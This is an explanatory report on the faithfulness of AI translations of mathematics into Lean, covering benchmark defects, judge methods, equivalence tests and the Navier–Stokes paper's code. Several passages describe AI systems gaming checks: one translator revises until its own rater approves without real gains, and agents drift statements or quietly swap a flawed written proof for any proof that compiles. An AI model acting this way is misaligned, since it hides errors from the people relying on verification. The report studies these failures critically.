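(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
```

Under the hypothesis, no number N' smaller than N is a period of the word W. But N' can be 0, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. The hypothesis therefore contradicts itself, so a very short proof was enough. CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

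If the empty condition is only one part of a statement, the statement as a whole may become false. A theorem in *Beyond Compilation* says that a complex analytic function g on a domain has a logarithm exactly when two conditions hold: g is never zero, and g sends every loop in the domain to a loop that one can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent translated the second condition roughly as follows:

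```lean
∀ x : Z, ∀ γ : Path x x,
  ∃ γ₀ : Path (g x) (g x), Path.Homotopic γ₀ (Path.refl _)
```

For every loop γ, this condition requires that some loop γ₀ shrink to a point. It doesn't relate γ₀ to γ, so a constant loop always satisfies it. The Lean theorem therefore states that every analytic function without zeros has a logarithm, which is false, for instance, for g(z) = z on the plane with 0 removed.

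Translators also leave out parts of a problem. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks solvers to prove an inequality and find when equality holds, but several widely used Lean versions contain only the inequality. The same thing happens with research papers. Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI manuscripts with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

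### False acceptance and false rejection

| Change | Example | Lean statement | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped hypothesis | Extreme value theorem without "nonempty" | Stronger, here false | False rejection |
| Added hypothesis | `HasSum` for ordinary convergence | Weaker | False acceptance |
| Swapped quantifiers | x may depend on y | Here trivially true | False acceptance |
| Wrong domain, in the conclusion | Fermat's equation with zero | Here false | False rejection |
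| Wrong domain, in a hypothesis | Divisors of zero | Trivially true | False acceptance |
| Lean's arithmetic | b² − 4b + 5 in ℕ | Here false, elsewhere too easy | Either |
| Missing part | Inequality without the equality case | Weaker | False acceptance |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured both effects. They gave two AI provers 20 benchmark problems with proven defects, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In a different benchmark, where earlier translators had weakened the statements, correcting them lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark can contain both kinds of error, so its overall score may look reasonable while many individual results are wrong.

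A false formal statement can still lead to a false acceptance if the system is allowed to disprove it. Benchmarks of open conjectures often count a proof of the negation as a solution, and a careless translation may have an easy counterexample that doesn't apply to the original conjecture. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, notes that mistranslated conjectures are probably easier to settle than faithful ones, so they should be more common among the solved problems. There is little sign of this so far. A human reviewed all 44 conjectures that an earlier system had resolved and found no mistranslations.

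An unprovable statement can also waste a lot of work. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports that three false statements survived several rounds of an AI agent's own review during the construction of a Lean library for statistical learning theory. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed increasingly drastic changes to the proofs until a person found counterexamples.

A successful proof shows that the Lean statement is true, which is sometimes the best evidence available that the statement was translated correctly. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all of these groups. Its Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest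 evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and unprovable. But if a definition were too broad and allowed extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker and the proof would still work.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, divide translation errors more finely, into 28 types in three groups:

- Semantic errors change the mathematics, for instance through a wrong quantifier or a confusion between a bound and a maximum that is actually reached.
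- Constraint errors change the conditions under which the statement applies, such as the range of a variable or a missing premise.
- Implementation errors come from Lean itself, such as subtraction that stops at zero, or operators that Lean groups differently from ordinary notation.

The researchers began with about 2,000 faulty translations and revised their error categories until new examples rarely required another one. Errors that fit several categories are assigned to one by a fixed order of priority. The researchers then used a language model to insert errors of each type into correct Lean statements. About 56,000 of the 70,000 altered statements still compiled, so compiling is a weak test of whether a translation preserves meaning. Because the errors were inserted deliberately, their frequencies in the collection don't indicate how often each type occurs in practice.

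### How often translations go wrong

*Beyond Compilation* has the most careful measurements of how often translations into Lean are faithful. Zhang and colleagues asked eight AI systems to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks. One system was their own agent, built around GPT-5.2, that could search Mathlib, request drafts from a specialized translation model, and read Lean's error messages. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10. The agent's translations compiled 87.2% of the time but met the full standard for faithfulness only 57.7% of the time.

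The researchers checked the judges' verdicts against human ones. Three reviewers, two of whom wrote the paper, examined all 67 of the agent's translations that had compiled but failed the judges. A majority found 54 unfaithful and the other 13 faithful. An expert also checked 70 translations that both judges had accepted and confirmed that 67 were faithful. The three reviewers then scored a random sample of Aristotle's translations, and the automatic verdict matched the majority in 54 of 59 cases. From these checks, the researchers estimate that about 30% of the agent's compiling translations were unfaithful.

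Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. In the random sample, pairs of reviewers agreed on only 76% to 91% of cases. Checks in Lean later showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations, including the one with `HasSum` and one that omitted the hypothesis a ≤ b.

GPT-5.2 produced more faithful translations when it could read Lean's error messages, but it also produced more that compiled and failed the judges. Without tools, it produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. With the error messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, so the number that compiled but failed the judges rose from 9 to 76. With feedback available, the judges accepted 83% of translations that took one or two steps and only 12% of those that took 19 or more. Harder statements take more steps, but the agent may also change a statement's meaning as it keeps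 editing to remove errors.

Newer models do much better. The researchers gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools and with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. About 95% of the translations compiled, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the statements for each model. It rejected 54 translations that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed these rejections with access to Lean, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol. They found only four real translation errors and attributed 32 rejections to mistakes by the judge, 11 to defective textbook statements, and 7 to both. For example, GPT-5.2 had rejected unusual but equivalent formulations, and had given one model's translation 10 points and an identical one by the other model 2. For nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, Lean proved the two versions equivalent.

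Most of these rejections were mistaken because few of the translations were unfaithful. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of unfaithful translations and 10% of faithful ones. If 30 of 100 translations are unfaithful, it rejects 27 of those and 7 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are justified. If only 1 in 100 is unfaithful, it rejects about 11 faithful translations for each unfaithful one, and only 8% of its rejections are justified.

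The two models probably made more than these four errors. The two-stage review had missed about one error in six on translations with human labels, and Opus was reviewing some of its own work. Nobody checked the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. The textbooks are also public, so they may have been in the models' training data.

Mohammad and Sheikh report rates between these extremes. In their pilot study, 19% of 400 translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. In a separate set of 384 translations, which two experts labeled, 19.4% did. The paper does not name the AI system that produced the translations, so it is unclear whether the figures apply to current models.

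Experts make these mistakes too. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main results of 50 papers from one of the field's leading journals into Lean. They worked by hand for ten months and reviewed each statement in depth. When they then had AI models audit the files, the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50. This doesn't show that people translate worse than the newest models, because these statements involve harder mathematics than the textbook exercises.

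### When the original is unclear or false

Sometimes the Lean statement is wrong because the original was wrong. The usual wording of the extreme value theorem omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, so a literal translation is false. Zhang and colleagues found defects in 18 of their 227 textbook statements. Nine were false as written, seven had lost necessary context when the researchers extracted them, and two used an undefined term.

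A translator must then either copy the mistake or repair it. For three of the false statements, Claude Opus 5.5 added the missing hypothesis while GPT-6 Astra translated literally. GPT-5.2 gave the literal versions 10 points and rejected the repairs, but for a fourth statement it did the reverse. Neither choice is obviously wrong, since a literal translation shows that the text contains an error, while a repair gives the theorem the author probably meant.

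Browning and colleagues chose to repair such statements and asked the papers' authors when the intention was unclear. Besides the 11 mistakes in the Lean versions, the AI audit had found seven papers in which the theorem was false because an assumption, usually a trivial one, was missing. One of these theorems bounds a quantity by a multiple of a logarithm that is zero in a case the paper did not exclude. Other papers relied on conventions that specialists take for granted. For example, a "solution" of a differential equation can mean several things, and papers do not always specify which.

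It is not always possible to ask a problem's author which statement was intended. In November 2025, Aristotle proved a Lean version of Erdős problem 124 without human help. Nguyễn (2025) reported the proof on the Lean community's forum in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, and Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm the statement. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, explained that Erdős had asked the question in two versions. Aristotle had correctly proved the easier version, which came from two obscure 1997 problem collections, but the harder one, from a 1996 paper Erdős wrote with three coauthors, remained open.

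Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a mistranslation that nobody noticed until the AI found a trivial proof. But according to Bloom, the Lean statement matched a question that Erdős had published, which suggests that the translation was accurate. Bloom speculates that Erdős may have meant to repeat the harder question and written it down wrongly, but Erdős died in 1996 and cannot confirm this. Translation errors do occur in Lean versions of his problems. In problem 480, for instance, somebody wrote m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

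Ambiguity can also leave a problem partly solved. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, examined the results of another AI agent, which had resolved nine Lean statements from seven Erdős problems. They count only four of the problems as unambiguously resolved. Problem 741 concerns the density of sets of whole numbers, and density has several definitions. The agent disproved part of the problem under one definition and proved the same part under a second, and the question is still open under a third.

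## How can a changed statement be caught?

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the sentence it came from, so a person or a language model has to compare the two. Researchers have tried to make this comparison more reliable by training better judges or by turning part of it into something a program can compute.

### Asking a model to compare the two statements

The simplest method is to show a language model the original sentence and the Lean statement and ask whether they mean the same thing. *CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained models for this task by rewarding verdicts that matched expert labels, and tested them on 500 pairs, half of them faithful. The best model accepted 14.4% of the unfaithful pairs and rejected 11.6% of the faithful ones. Before training, the same model's error rates were 24.8% and 4.0%, so training mostly made it stricter. Gemini 2.5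 Pro, a general model from 2025, accepted 17.2% of the unfaithful pairs and rejected 4.4% of the faithful ones.

These figures slightly overstate performance, because 50 of the 250 unfaithful statements did not compile and came with Lean's error messages. If the trained critic rejected all 50, it accepted 18% of the unfaithful statements that did compile.

Even an imperfect critic helps when the translator can retry. On 300 competition problems, people judged 42.7% of translations correct when the translator had one attempt, 59.0% when it retried until the code compiled, and 86.0% when it retried until the critic also approved. But in a sample of 500 problems, only 12.6% passed on the first attempt and 52.8% within 200 attempts.

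*SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) presents a translation system of the same name, built around a more detailed critic called a rater. The rater splits the original into components and checks the Lean statement for missing, wrong or extra ones. It also scores the overall match and the code quality. A statement that falls short on any of seven scores goes back for revision, along with the rater's explanation and a suggested repair.

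The rater gave the right verdict 85.7% and 88.8% of the time on two public collections of labeled translations, but the reported precision and recall imply that it accepted about 24% of the unfaithful translations in one collection and 8% in the other. On 45 drafts that the researchers chose for their difficulty, it agreed with the majority of three experts 71.1% of the time.

A system that revises its work until a judge approves may learn only to satisfy that judge. With compiler feedback alone, Sage produced translations that compiled and that its rater approved for 74.7% of 300 competition problems. A separate model judge's approval rate was 75.0%. When Sage also used the rater's criticism to revise, the rater's approval rate rose to 93.7%, but the other judge's rose only to 77.3%.

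The separate judge has its own bias, against statements that leave a problem's answer open. Many competition problems ask for an answer, such as the minimum of a function, and a translator without the solution has to either guess the answer or leave it open. Sage leaves it open, and in a test without solutions the judge objected to that choice in 76.8% of its rejections. When a simpler version of the system guessed instead, 46% of the answers it wrote into its theorems were false.

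### Translating back into words

Another method has one model translate the Lean statement into English and a second model compare that English with the original. *AIProver* (2026) argues that translating in this direction is easier because a Lean statement spells out every hypothesis, type and quantifier, whereas someone translating into Lean must guess what the author left unsaid. The errors that remain are mostly omissions and loose paraphrases, which the second model can catch.

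Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, remove all comments from the Lean code so that the translator has to rely on the code itself. They also give the comparison to a separate model, because a model doing both tasks might notice an inconsistency and ignore it.

Even an accurate back-translation can hide an error, because the same notation can mean different things in Lean and in ordinary mathematics. The earlier example about numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5 went wrong because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero. The Lean version translates back to "numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where b is a positive whole number", which matches the original exactly and so doesn't reveal the error. A model that recognizes a well-known theorem may also write the usual version from memory, restoring a hypothesis that the Lean code lacks.

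*Symbolic Informalization* (2026) instead proposes using fixed rules to translate the formal statement back into natural language. A rule-based program cannot restore a missing hypothesis from memory, but it would still print Lean's subtraction as an ordinary minus sign unless someone wrote a rule for it.

### Round trips

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a model formalizes a sentence, translates the result back into English, and formalizes that English again without access to the first version. A solver then checks whether the two formalizations are logically equivalent, so the two English texts don't have to be compared. If the formalizations are not equivalent, a model looks for the step that changed the meaning and repairs it.

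The researchers tested the method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, not on mathematics. Before any repairs, between 45% and 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the legal code. One of the researchers also read 25 formalizations without knowing the solver's verdicts, and found minor flaws in one of the 14 that had passed and three of the 11 that had failed. The other eight that had failed were faithful. A failure is therefore weak evidence that the first formalization is wrong. The meaning can also change when the formalization is translated back into natural language or when that text is formalized again.

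The method misses any error that carries through every translation step. If the first formalization drops a condition, the English made from it and the second formalization also lack that condition, so the two formalizations agree. A separate language model compared the English texts and found signs of a changed meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed, although the researchers consider that signal noisy.

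The solver settled each of these legal rules in under a second. Lean's language is far richer, and no program can decide, for every pair of Lean statements, whether the two are equivalent, so showing that two statements are equivalent requires finding a proof.

### Proving equivalence to a trusted statement

If an expert has already written a correct Lean version, one can try to prove that a new translation is equivalent to it. The proof can succeed even if the two versions use different notation, which can mislead methods that compare the structure of the code. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) describes a structural metric that rejected a translation for writing the same function type in a different notation.

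However, proving that two statements are logically equivalent doesn't show that they mean the same thing. Any two theorems are equivalent, because one can prove each without using the other. Lean would therefore accept a proof that "the sum of two odd integers is even" is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. It would also accept a proof that the extreme value theorem is equivalent to the mistranslation with swapped quantifiers, which is also true and has a one-line proof.

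Hirtz and colleagues compared 91 of Sage's translations of International Mathematical Olympiad problems with versions written by people. A model searched for proofs that the two versions of each problem were equivalent, and Lean accepted 71. In one of them, the model had proved each statement separately, which doesn't show that the two mean the same thing. A second model, which read the proofs to catch such cases, excluded it.

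Lean accepted no equivalence proof for 20 translations, but only one of these was a clear mistake by Sage. In 11 others, the two versions represented the mathematics differently, and nobody could settle whether they were equivalent. For example, one version might use the condition that a polynomial's roots are distinct, and the other that its discriminant is nonzero. In the remaining eight, the human version was faulty or unfinished. One 1972 problem is to prove that any ten two-digit numbers contain two disjoint subsets with the same sum. The human version omitted the requirement that the subsets be nonempty, so two empty sets solve it.

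Even a correct reference may not match the original. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes a contest problem whose English and Lean versions are both correct and provable but are not translations of each other. The English version requires a possible solution, and the Lean version requires an additional one.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed a more controlled equivalence test in *SHADOWBENCH*. Suppose the trusted theorem says that A implies both B and C. They split it into two smaller theorems called shadows, "A implies B" and "A implies C", and use Lean to confirm that together these are equivalent to the trusted theorem. A new translation must imply each shadow, and the shadows together must imply the translation. A translation that leaves out C does not imply the second shadow. One that leaves out an assumption is stronger than the original, so the shadows do not imply it.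 The proofs of these implications are fixed in advance, and 77% of them need only one basic tactic, which leaves little room for proving a hard theorem from scratch.

The researchers compared this test with other methods on translations of graduate and research-level theorems. Their reported rates correspond to 242 translations that compiled, of which experts judged 43 faithful:

| Method | Accepted | Faithful among those accepted |
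|---|---|---|
| Shadow test | 40 | 40 |
| Automatic equivalence prover (BEq+) | 20 | 8 |
| Majority vote of three language models | 17 | 4 |

Rejecting all 242 translations would have matched the experts' verdicts more often than either the vote or the equivalence prover did. The theorems in this benchmark are long and often need helper definitions. The vote of language models did much better on shorter undergraduate exercises. There, 86.5% of the translations it accepted were faithful, and it accepted 88.9% of the faithful ones.

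The shadow test is a good way to grade translation systems, but it needs a trusted Lean version to start from, so it can't check a theorem that nobody has formalized.

### Testing the Lean statement itself

Some tests need neither a trusted version nor a judge. Mei and Douglas developed two such tests while translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference from NIST, the US standards agency.

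The numerical check converts a Lean equation into a calculation, picks points in the stated domain and compares the two sides. It readily exposes a wrong sign or a missing factor. But if the Lean version covers too small a domain, the check will miss the error, because every point it picks will satisfy the equation. It can also miss an isolated point where the equation fails, and it does not work for definitions, limits or infinite sums.

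The vacuity check looks for statements that are vacuously true. Its main part, which requires a finished proof, replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary placeholder and compiles the proof again. If the proof still compiles, it doesn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other.

The researchers added this check after a mistake in a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function from optics. The reference work lists the zeros in one quadrant of the complex plane in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version ordered them by their real parts:

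```lean
(hmono : StrictMono (fun n ↦ (z n).re))
```

No such ordering exists. The large zeros lie close to the real axis, and a symmetry of the function reflects them to zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero can come first. The hypotheses therefore contradicted each other, which made the theorem's proof valid but worthless. The translation passed every language-model judge in the study and the back-translation check.

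Mei and Douglas combined these two checks with a direct comparison and a back-translation, and flagged a statement if any of the four objected. The table compares the combination with single judges on three labeled collections. The accepted-error rate is the share of accepted statements that are wrong. (This is different from the false acceptance rate.)

| Collection | Method | Accepted-error rate | Correct statements flagged |
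|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | Combined checks | 4.8% | 45.1% |
| | GPT-5.5 alone | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| | Opus 4.6 alone | 31.0% | 12.1% |
| *Beyond Compilation* | Combined checks | 1.9% | 38.4% |
| | GPT-5.5 alone | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| | Opus 4.6 alone | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| ProofNet | Combined checks | 9.2% | 14.7% |
| | GPT-5.5 alone | 14.8% | 8.0% |
| | Opus 4.6 alone | 21.4% | 0.6% |

The combined method has false acceptance rates of 1.7%, 2.8% and 6.9%, compared with 9.7%, 9.4% and 12.7% for GPT-5.5 alone, but it also flags many statements labeled correct. The first collection favors the combined method, because 76 of the 289 wrong statements in it are errors that the numerical and vacuity checks had already found during the project.

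Some of the labels were also wrong. A GPT-5.2 judge labeled the statements in the *Beyond Compilation* collection. When experts reviewed the flags on statements labeled correct, they found 61 defects and dismissed 35 flags as false alarms, so the 38.4% in the table overstates the false-alarm rate. The numerical check alone had flagged 41 of these statements, and all 41 had a real defect.

However, 43 of the 61 defects were errors in the original text. One exercise claims that for a well-behaved complex function f with f(0) ≠ 0, a single constant C satisfies

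|1 − Tₘ(z)/f(0)| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹

for all m and all |z| ≤ 1, where Tₘ is the Taylor polynomial of degree m. If f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, this becomes |z| ≤ C|z|², which is false for small z. The Lean translation was faithful, and all the other methods accepted it. The numerical check caught it because the check tests whether a statement is true, not whether it matches its source.

In ProofNet, the review found two defects in statements labeled correct. It found 205 defects in RLM25, a collection of about 620 statements from six research-level Lean projects, and 184 of those were translation defects. But RLM25 has no labels, and Mei and Douglas assumed that every pair was correct, so the 205 defects do not contradict an earlier judgment.

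### Matching phrase by phrase

Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, ask a model to link each phrase of the original to the matching Lean code and label every link faithful or unfaithful. A phrase with no counterpart is linked to nothing. The labels show where a translation went wrong, which a yes-or-no verdict doesn't. The model also receives the relevant definitions and conventions for both the original and the Lean code, because some statements can't be judged without context.

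One of their examples comes from a linear algebra textbook that defines **F** early on as either the real or the complex numbers. A Lean version of a later exercise covers only the complex case. The exercise never mentions **F**, so a judge who reads it without the rest of the book cannot notice the omission.

Their benchmark, FaithAlign, has 460 statements with 4,982 links that experts drew by hand. When the researchers used GPT-6 Astra's links to judge whether each statement was faithful, they were right 93.1% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements. But Astra found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective statements, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. It failed to link 68.6% of the defects that involved context. A person who repairs only what the model reports will often leave another mistake in place.

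The researchers also withheld the context from 85 statements that nobody could judge without it. Astra flagged the missing context in 28.2% of cases and gave a definite verdict in the rest. With the context restored, it judged nearly all the statements correctly, so its main weakness was in detecting missing context.

### When the definitions run to thousands of lines

Buzzard writes in his Xena Project post that a human Lean expert can usually, but not always, make the comparison easily. The exceptions are statements that use terms Mathlib does not yet define. One is the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in algebraic geometry. When Buzzard wrote, a proposed Lean version relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, partly because Mathlib did not define the cycle class map, which the conjecture needs.

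The other is the classification of finite simple groups. The file with Axiom's statement imports more than 250,000 lines of code, including the roughly 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Axiom's proof is Buzzard's best evidence that those definitions are right.

That is strong evidence against mistakes that leave a group off the list, since they would make the theorem false. These are also the mistakes we should expect in thousands of lines of intricate definitions, because if the definition of one sporadic group accidentally described a different group, the real one would probably be missing.

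The proof would still work if the list contained extra groups, but also proving that every group on the list is finite and simple would rule them out. Together, the two theorems would show that the list is exactly right, even if some of the names on it were wrong. Contradictory hypotheses are worse because they guarantee that a proof exists, and in the Fresnel example the proof succeeded because of the mistake.

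There is no such evidence for the Hodge conjecture, because the Lean code states it without proving it. One can still test the definitions by proving known facts about them. Han and colleagues discuss a related method that accepts a translated theorem if the results that depend on it still compile. They warn that a wrong statement can pass all of these tests.

### Is a statement easier to judge than a proof?

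Checking a theorem's formal statement is usually much less work than checking its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes a couple of lines to state in Lean, using definitions that Mathlib's reviewers have already checked, while Anthropic's proof has 13 million lines. Reviewers need to check a definition only once, however many theorems use it.

The advantage shrinks when the definitions are new and long, or when the original depends on unwritten conventions. It can disappear when the comparison is itself a mathematical problem. For example, a reader has to know a theorem to see that "the roots are distinct" and "the discriminant is nonzero" mean the same thing. Rejecting the Fresnel statement required knowing where the function's zeros lie, which is much of what the theorem was about.

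## Does a formal proof show that the written proof is right?

If a Lean statement matches the intended theorem, its proof uses only the standard axioms, and several kernels accept it, then the theorem's truth is about as certain as anything in mathematics. This does not show that the accompanying written proof is valid, because the kernels check only the Lean code, which may prove the theorem in a different way.

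*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that people use the word "autoformalization" for two tasks of very different difficulty. In the easier task, the theorem's statement is already in Lean, and an AI system succeeds if it finds any proof that compiles without `sorry` or extra axioms. In the harder task, the system must translate a whole text and preserve the meaning of every definition, lemma and step. Only a translation of the whole argument would show that the written proof is valid.

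### A wrong proof that came out right

One of their examples is the claim that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for real x ≥ −1. The claim is true, but the written proof is wrong. In essence, it goes like this:

> The polynomial has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². Neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1, and therefore p(x) ≥ 0.

The proof squares the wrong factor. Multiplying out (x − 1)(x + 1)² gives x³ + x² − x − 1, not p(x). The last step also fails, because x − 1 is negative whenever x < 1. At x = 0, the product is −1, while p(0) = 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x ≥ −1, so the theorem follows.

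The researchers gave the wrong proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model found the correct multiplicities and returned a valid proof. Such a proof can be very short:

```lean
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
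```

The third line states the factorization, and `ring` confirms it by algebra. If the line used the written proof's factorization, `(x - 1) * (x + 1)^2`, `ring` would fail and expose the mistake. But someone told only that the model translated the proof into Lean and that Lean accepted it could easily conclude that the written proof was correct.

A correct written proof can also become a different proof when a model formalizes it in Lean. Another example is the claim that if A is a real symmetric matrix, the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative. The written proof changes the basis so that A has its eigenvalues on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This doesn't affect the trace of A², which is therefore the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The model's Lean proof leaves A as it is and writes the trace of A² as the sum of all the products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ. Since A is symmetric,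 each product is the square aᵢⱼ². This argument doesn't use the theorem that symmetric matrices can be diagonalized, so the Lean code would not have revealed a misuse of that theorem in the written proof.

### Any proof that compiles will do

Bastounis and colleagues attribute these substitutions to how such systems work. The system receives the Lean statement and the written proof, drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the draft proves the statement, and no step compares the draft with the written proof.

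If the written proof depends on a false step, no formal draft that keeps the step can pass the checker. The system can succeed only by abandoning the step, which hides the error. A more capable model is more likely to do this because it can more easily find a way around the step.

Translating the finished Lean proof back into words and comparing it with the original would raise the same problem in reverse, the researchers say, because someone would have to check both the translation and the comparison. A stricter procedure would state the claim of each written step in Lean and keep it unchanged while looking for its proof, which leaves less room to repair the written argument.

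### The Navier–Stokes paper and its code

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and a Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can and published a paper and Lean code. The next day, Computational Complexity's blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) remarked that Lean was becoming a kind of time stamp, a way to claim a theorem before writing an explanation of it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related equations and held back one result because its Lean verification had not finished.

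Bastounis and colleagues compared two estimates in OpenAI's paper with the closest matches in the code. One estimate concerns an operator N that differentiates a function of two periodic variables in a fixed direction. It bounds N⁻¹F, the solution φ of the equation Nφ = F. If ‖F‖ₘ stands for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m takes, the two versions are:

- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
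- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean version is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of F. Both proofs use Fourier series, which express the functions as sums of waves with frequencies k. Inverting N can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives contributes m more such factors. Control of m + 4 derivatives of F offsets these with m + 4 factors of (1 + |k|)⁻¹. This leaves terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻³, which have a finite sum in two dimensions because the exponent is below −2. The Lean proof uses the exponent −4 instead, so it requires control of m + 5 derivatives.

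The paper's count is therefore sound despite the mismatch, but anyone who cites the four-derivative bound is relying on the written proof alone.

The other estimate is part of a proof that two solutions of the equations have the same velocity. The paper and the Lean proof both bound an integral involving the pressure difference between the two solutions. The paper's bound depends on B_R, which measures the size of the velocity difference in a region of radius about R. The Lean bound also depends on A_R, which measures how sharply the velocity difference varies. The researchers find the two bounds hard to compare, but the Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's version holds only at almost every moment.

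The methods differ too. Both arguments recover the pressure from the velocity with operators called Riesz transforms, and both need a bound on how much these operators can enlarge a function. The paper cites a theorem that gives this bound when a function's size is measured by integrating its absolute value to the power 3/2. The Lean proof uses only the bound for the power 2, which follows easily from Fourier analysis, and compensates with an inequality that involves a derivative. A_R comes from that inequality. Perhaps the AI system chose this route because the bound for the power 2 is easier to prove from scratch.

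The researchers also asked GPT-6 Astra about their suspicions regarding both estimates, and it described the discrepancies in a little over three minutes for each estimate. Their questions were leading, since they told the model they were concerned about an unfaithful translation. They also checked the text and the code by hand, which they call delicate and very time-consuming. They expect similar mismatches in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but have not examined it closely.

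The researchers accept that the Lean code shows the theorem in the Navier–Stokes paper to be correct, and they do not say that the paper is wrong. OpenAI had described the code as formalizing "the results presented in" its papers, which leaves open whether the code follows the papers' arguments. The researchers advise refereeing the written proof like any other.

An error in the written proof matters even when the theorem is true, because mathematicians read proofs for methods and lemmas they can use elsewhere. Bastounis and colleagues imagine people accepting a wrong written proof of the Riemann hypothesis because a different proof, written in Lean, is valid. Everyone would then know that the hypothesis is true but misunderstand why. They add that future AI models would learn from the faulty text.

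### Is faithful translation impossible?

The same researchers prove a theorem that seems to rule out reliable translation. Their example is a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation, p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0, has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if such an n exists.

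Sometimes there isn't. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so the textbook's definition fails. A Lean translation can compile all the same if it defines n like this:

```lean
noncomputable def n_e : ℕ := sInf {n : ℕ | B_e n}
```

`B_e n` means that the equation for n has no solution. `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Lean therefore takes n = 0 and r = 1, and confirms the algebra for a number that the textbook fails to define.

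By the theorem, no program can decide for every polynomial whether there is an n for which the equation has no solution, once there are at least nine unknowns x₁, …, xₖ. The proof uses the solution of Hilbert's tenth problem, which makes it possible to encode any computer program in a polynomial equation. The equation for n has a solution exactly when the program stops on the input n, so some equation has no solution exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Deciding whether there is such an input is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program stops on one given input. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem in every case.

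More complicated definitions produce still harder questions, without limit. The researchers say informally that faithful autoformalization is harder than any computational problem. More exactly, they rank problems by how many successive limits a computation needs to solve them, and faithful autoformalization exceeds every finite rank.

The theorem applies to a translator that handles every possible text and always answers, either with a faithful translation or with the verdict that none exists. It does not cover a translator that may reply "I can't tell", and the researchers agree that a trustworthy system will have to leave some cases undecided. The translator could also add an explicit hypothesis that n is the smallest number of the required kind, so that the reader sees the assumption and nobody has to settle it before the passage is translated.

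A worst-case result like this is weak evidence about ordinary texts. No program can decide which mathematical statements are provable either, yet AI systems still prove hard theorems. The difficulty in the example is also a missing existence proof rather than ordinary ambiguity, such as uncertainty about which definition of density Erdős meant. It takes measurement to find out how often real translations go wrong, and the newest models seem to make few mistakes on textbook statements.

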